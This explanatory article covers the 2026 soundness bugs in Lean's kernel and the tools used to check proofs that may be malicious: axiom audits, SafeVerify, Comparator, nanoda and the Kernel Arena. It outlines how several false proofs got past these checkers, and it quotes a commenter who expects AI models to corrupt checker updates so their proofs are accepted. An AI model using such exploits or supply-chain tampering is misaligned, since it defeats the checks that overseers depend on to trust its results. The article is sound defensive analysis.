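The developers also stopped supporting old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions.

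Security researchers at Trail of Bits found another bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published on September 9, five days after Anthropic announced a real proof, shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and Trail of Bits stresses that it was not a kernel soundness bug. It could still mislead anyone who judges a proof by the check marks.

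### Which bugs survive export

Someone checking a stranger's proof needs to know whether any of these bugs still works after Lean exports the proof and a fresh copy of the kernel reads it. If it doesn't, the attacker needs a hostile program running alongside the kernel, so checking the exported proof in a separate process is enough protection. If it does, running the same kernel again won't help, and the user needs a corrected kernel or a different checker that catches the fault.

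The table lists the seven soundness bugs and the one possible soundness bug, based on the release notes and the test files.

| Fix | Fault | First fixed release | Survives export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR 14498 | Leftover variable in an opaque declaration (Hulin) | 4.32.1 | No |
| PR 14577 | Unchecked phantom argument (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | Yes |
| PR 14607 | Too few checks for leftover variables (possible soundness bug) | 4.33.0 | No |
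| PR 14609 | Fault in the module system | 4.33.0 | No |
| PR 14613 | Type not recognised as a possible proposition | 4.33.0 | Yes |
| PR 14616 | Name clash with the copies of nested types | 4.33.0 | No |
| PR 14806 | Equality cache that depended on earlier comparisons | 4.33.1 | Yes |
| PR 14807 | Wrong answer when a type's status could not be computed | 4.33.1 | Yes |

Four of the seven confirmed bugs persist after export. According to the test page, kernels affected by the equality cache bug rebuild the same broken induction rule when they read the exported file. The four bugs are unlikely to affect ordinary Lean because each needs a deliberately constructed input.

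### Isabelle and Rocq

Many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs, and Paulson acknowledges that someone could discover a "new and monstrous" one tomorrow. Reports of soundness bugs in Coq appeared periodically because its kernel had many features that interacted in complicated ways. Lean's designers had those reports in mind when they chose a smaller set of basic rules.

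The August bugs look much like the ones they had hoped to avoid. The equality cache was a reasonable way to save time, and automatically generated induction rules spare users a great deal of work. The exploit needed both, along with proof irrelevance. This is evidence that the Collatz episode was not just a peculiarity of nested types, but it doesn't show that Lean is less reliable than Isabelle or Rocq. A fair comparison would require searching all three for bugs with similar intensity.

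### What a rising count means

The number of known bugs rose sharply in the summer of 2026 because the search for them changed, not because the kernel had suddenly become worse. Lean 4.28.0, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1* (2026) dates to February 17, already accepted the Collatz exploit and all four of the August test files described above, so those faults had existed for at least five months before anyone reported them. *Lean 4.34.0* attributes the three August discoveries to adversarial testing with AI, but Max, in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, considers it unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately.

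Each fix makes the kernel safer, but the number of bugs found isn't enough to estimate how many remain. That also requires knowing how thoroughly people have searched and whether new searches still find bugs. New searches in August did find more. Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, contained the fixes for Selsam's first batch but still accepted proofs of False that exploited the equality cache. In October, de Moura still described AI agents as very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel. A long period in which several strong models searched independently and found nothing would be better evidence that the kernel is sound than a low count from years when few people were looking.

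## What axiom audits and Comparator check

Most people who receive a Lean proof run `#print axioms`, which shows what the proof assumes, and few look for kernel bugs. According to Lean's guidance on validating proofs, this check is meaningful if the authors were trying to write a valid proof and at worst made mistakes. The guidance recommends Comparator for proofs that may be malicious, and it counts every unreviewed AI-generated proof among them.

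### What the axiom list contains

When a proof is complete, Lean's editor displays blue double check marks beside the theorem. They mean that the kernel accepted a proof based on whatever came earlier, so they appear even if an earlier lemma still contains a `sorry`. `#print axioms` follows the proof back through every theorem it uses and lists all the axioms it finds. For mathlib's theorem that 2 is prime, the output is:

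```
'Nat.prime_two' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's *Axioms* gives their formal statements:

- `propext : (a ↔ b) → a = b` lets a proof replace a statement with an equivalent one anywhere.
- `Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α` is what Lean uses to derive the law that every statement is either true or false.
- `Quot.sound : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b` is what Lean uses to derive that two functions are equal if they always give the same output for the same input.

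The axiom list describes a particular proof, so two proofs of the same theorem can have different lists. An example from a Lean forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) gives two proofs of 1 + 1 = 2. The proof by `rfl` needs no axioms, while the one by `norm_num`, a command that automates arithmetic, needs `propext`.

Any other name in the list needs an explanation:

| Name in the list | What it means |
|---|---|
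| `sorryAx` | The theorem, or something it uses, contains a `sorry` or an unfinished proof |
| A name containing `_native` | The proof relies on the result of running compiled code |
| Anything else | Someone added an axiom |

The first entry exists because Lean implements `sorry` as an axiom that supplies a proof of anything. A user can write an equally powerful axiom by hand:

```
axiom trust_me : False
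theorem zero_eq_one : 0 = 1 := False.elim trust_me
#print axioms zero_eq_one
-- 'zero_eq_one' depends on axioms: [trust_me]
```

Lean accepts this file because it can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. The reader has to judge, and a bad axiom can look reasonable. For example, some programming languages guarantee that if a function works on lists of any type, as list reversal does, applying it and then changing every item gives the same result as changing the items first. Adding this as an axiom in Lean leads to a contradiction, because a Lean function can depend on which type it receives.

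*Axioms* uses a function that empties any list of natural numbers and leaves other lists unchanged. We start with a list whose only item isn't a natural number. If we change the item to 42 and then apply the function, we get an empty list. If we apply the function first and then change the item, we get a list containing 42. The proposed axiom would make these two lists equal.

Projects can also automate the audit with `#guard_msgs`. This command compares Lean's output with a saved copy, so the build fails if a library update introduces a new axiom.

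### Results from compiled code

The kernel can do calculations, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` hands a calculation to Lean's compiler, runs the resulting program and has the kernel accept the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler as well as the kernel, which is often a sensible trade-off for speed. For example, `bv_decide` uses compiled code to settle questions about fixed-length bit strings, and it is generally trustworthy according to Lean's guidance.

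Trail of Bits exploited that dependence in its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which earned blue check marks in September. The string function at fault should return an empty string when asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely large position. Lean's logical definition did that, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece was empty and `native_decide` to prove that the same piece contained text. Together, the two proofs imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch between the two versions five days after the report.

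`#print axioms` exposes this proof because it lists `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` alongside the three standard axioms. Since Lean 4.29.0, each `native_decide` calculation has had its own axiom. Earlier versions used a general one, `Lean.trustCompiler`, so that is the name to look for in older proofs.

A proof of this kind doesn't need a bug. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, defines a value as `true` and uses a legitimate Lean feature to make the compiler run `false` instead. The feature lets programmers substitute faster code, and Lean doesn't check that the substitute gives the same answers. Ordinary evaluation and compiled code then give different results, which allows a three-line proof of False. An unexpected `_native` axiom in a stranger's proof is therefore a good reason to reject the proof, or at least to ask for a version without the axiom.

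### Why the Collatz proof had a clean list

Lean's regression test for the Collatz bug describes the resulting proof of False as "axiom-free". `#print axioms` therefore lists nothing suspicious. Its output is correct about which axioms the proof uses, but it doesn't show whether the kernel was right to accept the proof.

An axiom audit reliably identifies the assumptions a proof uses only if every step from those assumptions to the conclusion is valid. The kernel checks those steps, and the audit doesn't recheck them. A clean list therefore gives no independent evidence that the kernel was right, so the audit isn't a separate safeguard against a soundness bug.

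Lean's axiom audit had passed a false theorem before. In September 2023, Kevin Buzzard ran it on a proof of False made with a trick tactic called `falso`, and Lean reported that the proof did not depend on any axioms (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). One participant thought academic fraud was the most realistic danger. A researcher could hide the trick in an impressive-looking tactic and publish whatever it proved, although others who tried it might notice that it also proved false statements. The same participant pointed out that an external checker would detect the trick. The Collatz file, by contrast, did not fail when it was checked again outside Lean.

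### SafeVerify and the malformed number

SafeVerify was an earlier attempt to automate these checks for proofs from strangers. It takes two of Lean's compiled files: a target with the theorems to prove and a submission with the proofs. It runs the declarations in both through the kernel again, checks that the statements match, and allows only the three standard axioms. According to the *SafeVerify* documentation, the tool has checked some submissions to the official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a mathematics benchmark, and to TheoremMarketplace, a site that offers bounties for proofs.

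In January 2026, Hanson posted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed. A metaprogram had put a malformed number into a definition. The kernel's fast built-in comparison for natural numbers returned false both when testing whether this number was less than or equal to a certain limit and when testing whether it was greater. One of the two must hold for any valid natural number, so this was a contradiction. The proof's axiom list contained only `propext`.

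lean4checker, the tool from which SafeVerify took most of its code, accepted the proof too. Both read compiled files, which preserve the malformed number exactly as the metaprogram made it. Comparator rejected the proof because it first has Lean write everything out as text. The malformed number came out as an ordinary number, and the contradictory comparisons no longer worked.

SafeVerify's maintainer released a fix less than six hours after the post. The tool was already supposed to ban definitions marked `unsafe`, which the trick needed, but it looked for them after a step that had discarded them. Henrik Böving, who designed Comparator's defences, thought the real problem was how Lean loads compiled files, not the number itself. Lean copies a file's contents into memory and follows the pointers there without checking where they lead. Someone with the right skills could exploit this in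 many other ways that SafeVerify's fix doesn't block. Böving proposed that checkers not load such files at all. Comparator uses a text export instead, which protects it against this whole family of exploits.

### How Comparator judges a proof

The Lean FRO built Comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which language models compete at mathematics. It now also decides which solutions appear on Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems. Someone who wants to test a supposed disproof of Collatz would start by writing a challenge file:

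```
import Mathlib

def collatzStep (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

theorem collatz_fails :
    ¬ ∀ n : Nat, n > 0 → ∃ k, collatzStep^[k] n = 1 := sorry
```

The notation `collatzStep^[k] n` means the result of applying the step `k` times, starting from `n`. The author of the disproof submits a separate solution file, with the same theorem and a proof in place of the `sorry`. The tool's documentation, *Comparator*, describes what happens next:

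1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Building a Lean file can run the author's code. The sandbox blocks network access and stops that code from changing most files.
2. It exports both files as text. This gets rid of malformed objects such as Hanson's number. It also leaves behind anything a metaprogram did to the running copy of Lean, such as the old cache entry that Hulin's kernel bug needed.
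3. It compares the two theorem statements and every definition they use, including the built-in definitions that the kernel treats specially. This catches an author who has quietly changed the question.
4. It lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the challenger hasn't permitted. An unfinished proof fails here, as does the string trick from Trail of Bits.
5. It runs the exported solution through the kernel from the beginning, which catches theorems that a metaprogram inserted without having the kernel check them.

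Comparing definitions matters because two theorems can look identical and mean different things. Suppose the solution defines `collatzStep` to return its input unchanged. The text of the theorem could stay the same, and the theorem would be easy to prove, since a sequence starting at 2 would stay at 2 forever. `#print axioms` would show nothing wrong, but Comparator would reject the file because the definitions differ.

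The axiom check also runs on the exported proof, where the author can't tamper with it. Running `#print axioms` at the end of a stranger's file is reliable only if the file hasn't changed what the command does, and searching the text for the word `axiom` can miss one that a metaprogram added. The instructions for *FormalQualBench*, a benchmark of theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, call for checking every proof with Comparator and permitting only the three standard axioms. Under those settings, Comparator rejects any proof that depends on an extra axiom, however well the author hides it.

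These guarantees hold only if the sandbox is secure and the challenger hasn't compiled the solution before running Comparator, since the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. Landrun, the program that provides the sandbox, has a known weakness. The documentation gives a longer command that guards against this weakness until a fix arrives in Linux 7.1. Comparator also can't check whether the challenge file expresses the theorem the challenger intended.

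Some challenges leave a definition for the solution to fill in. For example, a challenger who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true might ask for a statement equivalent to it, expecting the answer "True" or "False" with a proof. The solution can instead give the conjecture itself as the answer. Every statement is equivalent to itself, so the proof is trivial and Comparator accepts it. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the solution supplies a definition.

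### Why the Collatz exploit still worked

In the January discussion, Böving described Comparator as a judge that nobody could trick "unless you actually find a bug in the kernel". Comparator's documentation also lists the kernel's correctness among its assumptions. Six months after the discussion, the Collatz exploit used a kernel bug, and according to the release note for Lean 4.32.2, it worked "even when using comparator".

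The other steps all worked as intended. The exploit only has to produce a definition that the kernel wrongly accepts, so it doesn't need to escape the sandbox. That definition is ordinary data, so the export preserves it. A proof of False can be used to prove the challenger's statement exactly as written, so the comparison finds no difference, and the axiom check finds nothing to reject. In the last step, Comparator gives the definition to the same kernel, which accepts it again because the same check is missing.

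Even the exploit's matching hashes survive the export, because the Collatz file pads its expressions until their true hashes match. Lean recalculates the hashes when it rebuilds the expressions from text, and it gets the same values. Recalculating would defeat the attack Böving had expected, in which someone stores a false hash alongside an expression.

Comparator's documentation comes close to predicting this failure. It argues that running the kernel inside Comparator's own process is safe because the worst outcome is that the kernel accepts something it should reject, and any trick that causes this would also work on a kernel running separately. That is a fair defence of the design, and it also explains why more isolation would not have helped. Comparator is good at making sure that the kernel receives the right statement and the real proof, which stops most of the easy ways to cheat.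 A successful run with the old kernel is still evidence that a proof didn't cheat in those ways, but it doesn't show whether the proof used the kernel bug.

The only remedy within Comparator is to use a better kernel or more than one. In July it could already run nanoda as well, but the sample settings in its documentation left that option off, as do those of *FormalQualBench*. De Moura reported in the post-mortem that, after the episode, the developers turned nanoda on by default at comparator.live, the public web version. For proofs that may be malicious, Lean's current guidance is to run `lake comparator --paranoid`, which checks the exported proof with several independently written kernels.

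## Re-checking proofs with independent kernels

Lean's developers have long advised users to export important proofs and run several external checkers on them. Breitner's reasoning is that a bug in one checker "would hopefully not be in the other one". The Collatz file got past both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, and in August another false proof got past both programs. A second checker adds less protection the more often it fails on the same proofs as the first.

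### How re-checking works

The program lean4export writes the finished proof to a text file, along with every definition and theorem that the proof uses directly or indirectly. Each piece of an expression gets a numbered entry, and entries refer to each other by number. To record `f x`, the file might use entry 7 for `f`, entry 8 for `x` and entry 9 for "apply 7 to 8". The resulting file is very long. In Breitner's online discussion *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), Hanson gives the example of a one-line Lean proof that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Its export is 572 lines long.

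The second program reads the file from the top and rechecks every theorem, definition and new data type. It accepts the file only if all of them pass.

The file also includes some facts that Lean's kernel has derived about its induction rules. A checker that relies on them can repeat a mistake made by the kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a program that derives these facts itself.

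All the checkers depend on lean4export. If it exported a different theorem from the one in the Lean file, every checker could work correctly and still accept a proof of the wrong statement.

### nanoda and lean4lean

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda with support from the Lean FRO. In *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)*, Bailey (2024) announced that nanoda could check Lean 4 exports and published a draft guide to writing a checker. Users can tell nanoda which axioms to allow, so it can also do the axiom audit.

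Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* classifies nanoda as an independent checker with a different implementation approach. Nanoda checks all of mathlib in 16 minutes of processor time, compared with about 34 for Lean's own kernel. Bailey attributes the difference to nanoda having only one job, which lets it use simpler data structures and memory management.

Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean mainly so that people could prove theorems about the checker itself, and based it directly on Lean's C++ kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore warns that the two probably share some bugs and that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". This makes it a weaker choice for someone who only wants an independent check of a proof.

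Adding checkers can catch more bad proofs, but it can also raise more false alarms. In late November 2026, the lean4lean checker rejected seven valid test files, including a 1.5-gigabyte one called `navier-stokes-euler`. Anyone who required every available checker to approve a proof would have had to reject that file or investigate the disagreement.

### The Kernel Arena

Breitner launched the Kernel Arena in January 2026. By February 25 it had five checkers: Lean's kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, a small checker by Breitner, and an unfinished one in Python. Breitner offered a drink to anyone who found a hole in his checker. By early December the arena had 36 entries, including checkers written in COBOL, TeX and x86-64 assembly.

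Every checker runs on the same exported files. The Lean Kernel Arena's table from late November covers 277 of them:

- 97 contain invalid proofs or definitions, which a checker should reject.
- 150 are valid, from one-line definitions to the whole of mathlib.
- 30 are corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

About half of the files are tutorial tests that each exercise a single feature. They helped expose problems in nanoda and lean4lean soon after Breitner wrote them.

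A checker can accept a file, reject it, or decline it because the file uses a feature the checker doesn't support. The arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declining. It ranks checters first by how few invalid files they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. This ordering makes sense because accepting an invalid file can make a false theorem look proved, which is worse than the time lost to a wrong rejection.

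In the November table, 15 of the 36 checkers rejected all 97 invalid files. Another 12 accepted none of them but declined at least one. The remaining nine accepted at least one invalid file.

### What the Collatz result in the table means

In November, 31 checkers rejected `nested-unused-param`, the arena's test based on the Collatz exploit, while three declined it and one ran out of time. Only metalean-fast, one of the newer entries, accepted it.

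The table is weaker evidence for this defence than it looks, because it shows the checkers after their authors had fixed them. Its Lean kernels date from November, and the current nanoda and lean4lean both include their fixes, so it doesn't show how well the versions in use in July would have done. It also leaves out the old 4.28.0 kernel, which accepted the file in Lean's earlier results for the test.

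The same caution applies to perfect scores. Even if the 97 invalid files were a random sample of bad proofs, a checker that rejected all of them could still miss up to about 3% of bad proofs, at the 95% confidence level. The files are far from random, because many come from bugs that people have already found. Developers can also download the files and keep fixing their checkers until they reject every one. A score of 97 out of 97 is therefore good evidence that a checker is free of those known bugs, but much weaker evidence about unknown ones.

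### How much protection two checkers give

Let p be the chance that the first checker misses a given bad proof, and q the chance that the second one does. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the checkers fail independently, the last factor is q and the result is pq. Otherwise it can be much higher.

Nobody has measured p or q for Lean checkers, so the numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that each checker misses 1% of bad proofs:

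| Illustrative assumption | Chance that both miss a bad proof |
|---|---|
| Their failures are unrelated | 1 in 10,000 |
| The second misses 30% of the proofs that fool the first | 30 in 10,000 |
| A few proofs are hard for every checker | About 81 in 10,000 |
| The second has exactly the same faults as the first | 100 in 10,000 |

The result in the third row can occur even if the checkers share no code. Suppose 1% of bad proofs use a feature so difficult to implement that each checker misses 90% of those proofs, but only 0.1% of the rest. Each checker still misses about 1% of bad proofs overall. But nearly all the failures involve the same feature, so the second checker adds little, even if its author never saw the first one's code.

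All these figures are for a bad proof picked at random. An attacker can try many and submit only one that works, and since Lean's kernel and nanoda are both public, the attacker can test candidates in private. Take the most favourable row, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a bad proof passes both. Someone who tries 10,000 unrelated candidates then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes:

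1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

The Collatz bug made it even easier to find a file that both checkers wrongly accept, because an attacker could use the argument that Lean's kernel ignored to hold any term that the other checker handled incorrectly. When someone is deliberately looking for such a file, whether they can find even one matters more than how rarely the checkers fail.

### Why checkers fail on the same proofs

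The most obvious reason two kernels can miss the same bug is shared code, as with the bug that lean4lean inherited from Lean's kernel. Lean4lean was almost certain to miss an exploit of that bug, however reliable it was in general. Rewriting a program in another language protects against some errors in compilers and libraries, but it preserves errors in the logic.

The arena's 36 entries therefore amount to fewer than 36 independent checkers. Two are versions of Lean's own kernel, and three more pairs have identical version numbers: kefir and kefir-wasm, pestka and pestka-wasm, and the two metalean entries. That leaves at most 32 separately written programs, and some of those started as copies of others. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* and *Checker "sonanoda"* each describe a copy of nanoda, though sonanoda no longer appears in the table. Another entry, kiota, is listed as "Not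 a nanoda fork".

Authors who start from scratch still have to rely mostly on Lean's kernel as a reference, because nobody has written a full specification. In January the arena marked nanoda wrong for accepting a "theorem" whose statement wasn't a proposition. Hanson asked whether this mattered, since it is mostly cosmetic. Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove False but thought checkers should match the official kernel on such points. Bailey added the check within half an hour. That was reasonable for compatibility, but authors who treat Lean's kernel as the specification can also copy its omissions. They don't always do so. For example, nanoda checked the phantom argument even though Lean's kernel didn't.

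Checkers also tend to fail on the same features. In November, nine checkers accepted invalid files, 29 times in total. If those mistakes had fallen at random on the 97 files, they would have hit about 25 different files, but they hit only 14. Six of the nine checkers accepted the same one, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. The five invalid files with "nested" in their names account for 16 of the 29 mistakes, when chance would give them one or two. Some of these mistakes are repeated by related checkers, but without metalean-slow, the nested files still account for 12 of 25. Lean's Collatz bug was also in nested types, so new checkers tend to be weakest in the same area where Lean's own kernel failed.

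Different checkers can also depend on the same underlying software. A checker written in Lean, such as lean4lean, relies on Lean's runtime, so it can be exposed to the same runtime bugs as the official kernel. nanoda doesn't use that runtime, so the reference-counting bug fixed in August didn't affect it. The Lean Language Reference says that independent kernels that don't use the GMP arithmetic library will catch errors caused by older versions of GMP.

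But a kernel with a separate history can still accept a false proof. The August bug in which Lean's kernel incorrectly determined whether a type was a proposition led to a false proof that nanoda accepted. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, which is more closely related to the official kernel, did not have that bug. Someone who had chosen nanoda for its independence would have missed the false proof, but lean4lean would probably have caught it, which is a good reason to run both.

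### Paulson's objection to proof objects

Paulson doubts that re-checking is worthwhile, and he considers stored proofs, or proof objects, a needless burden. On July 30, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

The alternative to storing a complete proof goes back half a century, to Robin Milner's programming language ML. Milner's design makes "theorem" a protected data type. Only the kernel can create a theorem, and only by applying a rule of logic to theorems it already has. If the kernel is correct, every theorem in the program must therefore have come from valid steps, and the program can discard those steps after taking them. Lean instead builds a complete proof term, which uses a lot of memory but can be checked by another program.

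Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. When the car breaks down, the spare doesn't work either, and towing it caused the breakdown. The last part refers to his view that systems with proof objects put too much into their kernels. That is a separate question from whether a second checker catches mistakes.

Two days later, de Moura reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He added that users need current versions of both programs. The first batch of kernel bugs that Selsam found gives his view some support, because nanoda caught all of them.

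Three weeks later the record was more mixed. Four of the confirmed soundness bugs from July and August survive export, which makes them the ones where a second checker matters most:

| Bug in Lean's kernel | Did nanoda reject the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom argument (Collatz) | The up-to-date version would have; the week-old version did not |
| Type not recognised as a possible proposition | Yes |
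| Equality cache that depended on earlier comparisons | Yes, both exploits |
| Wrong answer when a type's status could not be computed | No |

An up-to-date nanoda would therefore have stopped three of the four. That is much better than having no second checker, but four cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. Someone deliberately trying to get past both programs would probably succeed more often. Kumar's file, for example, got past the older nanoda.

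Paulson's claim now depends on what counts as detecting an error. In Selsam's cases, people found the bug in Lean's kernel first and learned afterwards that nanoda rejected the exploit. The table contains no bug that people first discovered through a disagreement between checkers. But the order doesn't matter to someone judging a stranger's proof, because nanoda would have rejected a file that exploited the equality cache whether or not anyone knew about the bug. The lack of earlier examples is also weak evidence, because people had found few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel before 2026, so a second checker had few chances to catch one.

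His complaint about the computing resources required is still partly right. The exported mathlib is 5.9 gigabytes, and Lean's kernel uses nearly 10 gigabytes of memory to check it. But the time needed for a second check has fallen sharply. The fastest arena entry, nano-lean, checks all of mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time. A second check is worth that time for a proof that might be malicious, even if the second checker catches only some of the bugs.

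### Faster updates and a new target

In response to the Collatz episode, Lean's developers turned on the external checker nanoda by default at comparator.live. They also now follow changes to nanoda daily, so that fixes reach their tools quickly. Together, these measures would have stopped the Collatz file at comparator.live in July. People who install *Comparator* themselves still have to add nanoda as an optional extra.

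In its July 28 release note, the Lean FRO promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. De Moura reported that the organisation was also approaching experts who could write new kernels. According to Breitner, the developers have since been simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. That could also reduce the overlap, since fewer features would be difficult for every author.

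Fast updates also create a risk of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software before it reaches the user. If someone slipped malicious code into nanoda, daily tracking could deliver it to everyone who relies on those tools before anybody noticed. A commenter on Hacker News expects AI models to try this far more often than they exploit soundness bugs to get proofs accepted, though the commenter didn't know what protections were already in place. The attacker wouldn't need to understand type theory, because a changed checker could accept everything, or any file that contains a secret marker.

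Slower updates would leave known bugs unfixed for longer, as the week-old nanoda did. It is safer to run the newest nanoda alongside an older version that someone has reviewed, and to require both to accept a proof. The older version may have known bugs, but they can't make the result worse because the newest version must also accept the proof. An attacker who had corrupted the latest update would also need a bad proof that the older version accepts. Using checkers from different maintainers adds protection, as long as neither checker automatically copies its updates from the other.

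## Smaller kernels and formally verified checkers

Running more checkers makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, but someone who searches long enough may still find a file that passes them all. Shrinking the kernel until there is little in it to get wrong goes further, as does proving mathematically that a checker never accepts a false proof. Paulson argued for a smaller kernel in July, while Breitner considers verified checkers the real fix. Lean has included a verified checker since October.

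### Theorems that only the kernel can make

Milner's idea of a protected "theorem" type comes from LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s, and people still call it the LCF design. The kernel offers the rest of the system a short list of functions that produce theorems. HOL Light, a proof assistant built this way, has ten basic ones. Three of them, slightly simplified, are:

```
REFL     for any term t, gives           ⊢ t = t
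MK_COMB  from ⊢ f = g and ⊢ a = b, gives ⊢ f a = g b
EQ_MP    from ⊢ p = q and ⊢ p, gives     ⊢ q
```

The symbol ⊢ marks a theorem. The programming language stops other code from creating theorems directly, just as it stops a program from adding a number to text.

Everything else has to come from these functions. For example, HOL Light's kernel has no rule for turning s = t into t = s. Code outside the kernel derives it:

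1. Start with the theorem s = t.
2. Use `REFL` to get s = s.
3. Use `MK_COMB` to replace the first s with t, which shows that the statements "s = s" and "t = s" are equal.
4. Use `EQ_MP` to get from s = s to t = s.

A mistake in this routine can produce an error message or a useless theorem, but not a false one. HOL Light's automation can therefore be large and complicated without users having to trust it.

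This protection depends on the programming language. HOL Light runs in OCaml, whose `Obj.magic` function lets a program treat any value as having any type. A hostile proof script could use it to forge a theorem. The LCF design is very good at containing mistakes, but scripts from untrusted authors need extra precautions.

### Deriving data types instead of building them in

The LCF design keeps untrusted code out of the kernel, but developers can still make the kernel large. Paulson wants them to assume a few axioms and derive data types and recursion from those. He repeats Bertrand Russell's criticism that postulating what one wants avoids the work of deriving it.

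Take the even numbers, defined as what we get by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 2. Lean's kernel accepts this kind of definition directly and generates an induction rule for it. In set theory, we can instead consider an operation on sets of numbers:

F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ S}.

Adding elements to S never removes any from F(S). A general theorem about such operations gives us a smallest set E with F(E) = E, and E is the set of even numbers. We can also prove induction. If a property holds for 0, and for n + 2 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number in E, because E is the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. The definition adds no new axioms, so it can't introduce a contradiction.

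Recursive functions take more work. The system first needs a relation with no infinite descending chains, such as "less than" on the natural numbers. It then proves by induction on that relation that a function with the desired equations exists. Paulson compares building this to breaking rocks, but Isabelle's developers have done it, and their code for data types and recursion is outside the kernel.

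In a system like this, the mistake behind the Collatz file would have been much less serious. If the code for nested types failed to check an argument, it would eventually attempt a step that doesn't follow from the axioms. The kernel would reject that step, and the user would see an error instead of a proof of False.

### HOL Light's kernel and Lean's

Paulson recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness. The two kernels differ greatly in size and content:

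| | HOL Light | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | A few hundred lines of OCaml | Several thousand lines of C++ |
| New data types | Derived from existing types | Built in, including mutual and nested types |
| Induction rules | Proved outside the kernel | Generated by the kernel |
| Calculation | Every step is a theorem | The kernel computes, with fast built-in arithmetic |
| Record of the proof | None by default | A complete proof term |

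A HOL Light user can define a new type only by selecting part of an existing one and proving that the part isn't empty. The kernel's three axioms provide an infinite type, a form of the axiom of choice, and a rule about equality of functions.

Lean's kernel handles much more. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists names, universe levels, expressions and declarations among the kernel's components. Declarations include inductive types.

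None of the four confirmed bugs that survived export in the summer has a counterpart in HOL Light's kernel. One was in nested types. The other three came from deciding by computation whether two terms are equal or whether a type is a proposition, and HOL Light's kernel does neither. This is good evidence for Paulson's view that features in the kernel are a source of soundness bugs. We can't infer from it how many bugs of other kinds a similar AI-assisted search of HOL Light would find.

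### What Lean gains from its larger kernel

Paulson is not sure why type theories like Lean's don't derive recursion from something more basic, and he suspects a technical reason. Part of the answer is that Lean's kernel has to compute to compare types, because Lean's types, unlike HOL Light's, can depend on numbers. For example, `Vector Nat 4` is the type of lists of exactly four natural numbers. If a function returns a `Vector Nat (2 + 2)`, the kernel computes that 2 + 2 is 4 and treats the two types as the same. If this equality were available only as a theorem, the proof would need an explicit conversion from one type to the other. Such conversions accumulate quickly in large proofs, so Lean's designers have a good reason to make the rules for recursion part of what the kernel computes.

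The other benefit is the proof term. A HOL Light theorem normally exists only in the memory of the running program, so anyone who doubts it has to rerun the author's script, which is unattractive if the author is an untrusted AI system. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which one party produces and another can check with little computation. Because Lean stores these certificates, its developers can add a better checker without rebuilding Lean, and users can recheck old proofs with it. The benefit is much greater if the better checker has itself been proved correct.

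### Is Lean's theory consistent?

Such a proof is only possible if Lean's rules don't lead to a contradiction. Hales begins an account of Lean's reliability with Russell's 1901 paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Zermelo's axioms for set theory avoid the paradox by not allowing anyone to construct the set, while type theory avoids it by making it a syntax error to ask whether something is a member of itself. Hales reassures mathematicians used to set theory by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate set theory into type theory and a version of type theory back into set theory.

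Carneiro worked out the translation for Lean in 2019. It turns every type into a set and every member of the type into an element of that set. A true proposition becomes a set with one element, and a false one becomes the empty set. This makes any two proofs of a proposition equal, as Lean requires. It also rules out a proof of False, which would have to be an element of the empty set.

The translation needs very large sets, whose sizes are called inaccessible cardinals. Lean arranges its types in levels, called universes, so that no type contains itself, and the model uses these cardinals to interpret the higher levels. Any one proof uses only finitely many levels, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. In the other direction, Lean can construct models of ZFC with any finite number of them. The two theories are therefore equiconsistent, meaning that Lean's theory is consistent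 if and only if, for every finite number n, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is.

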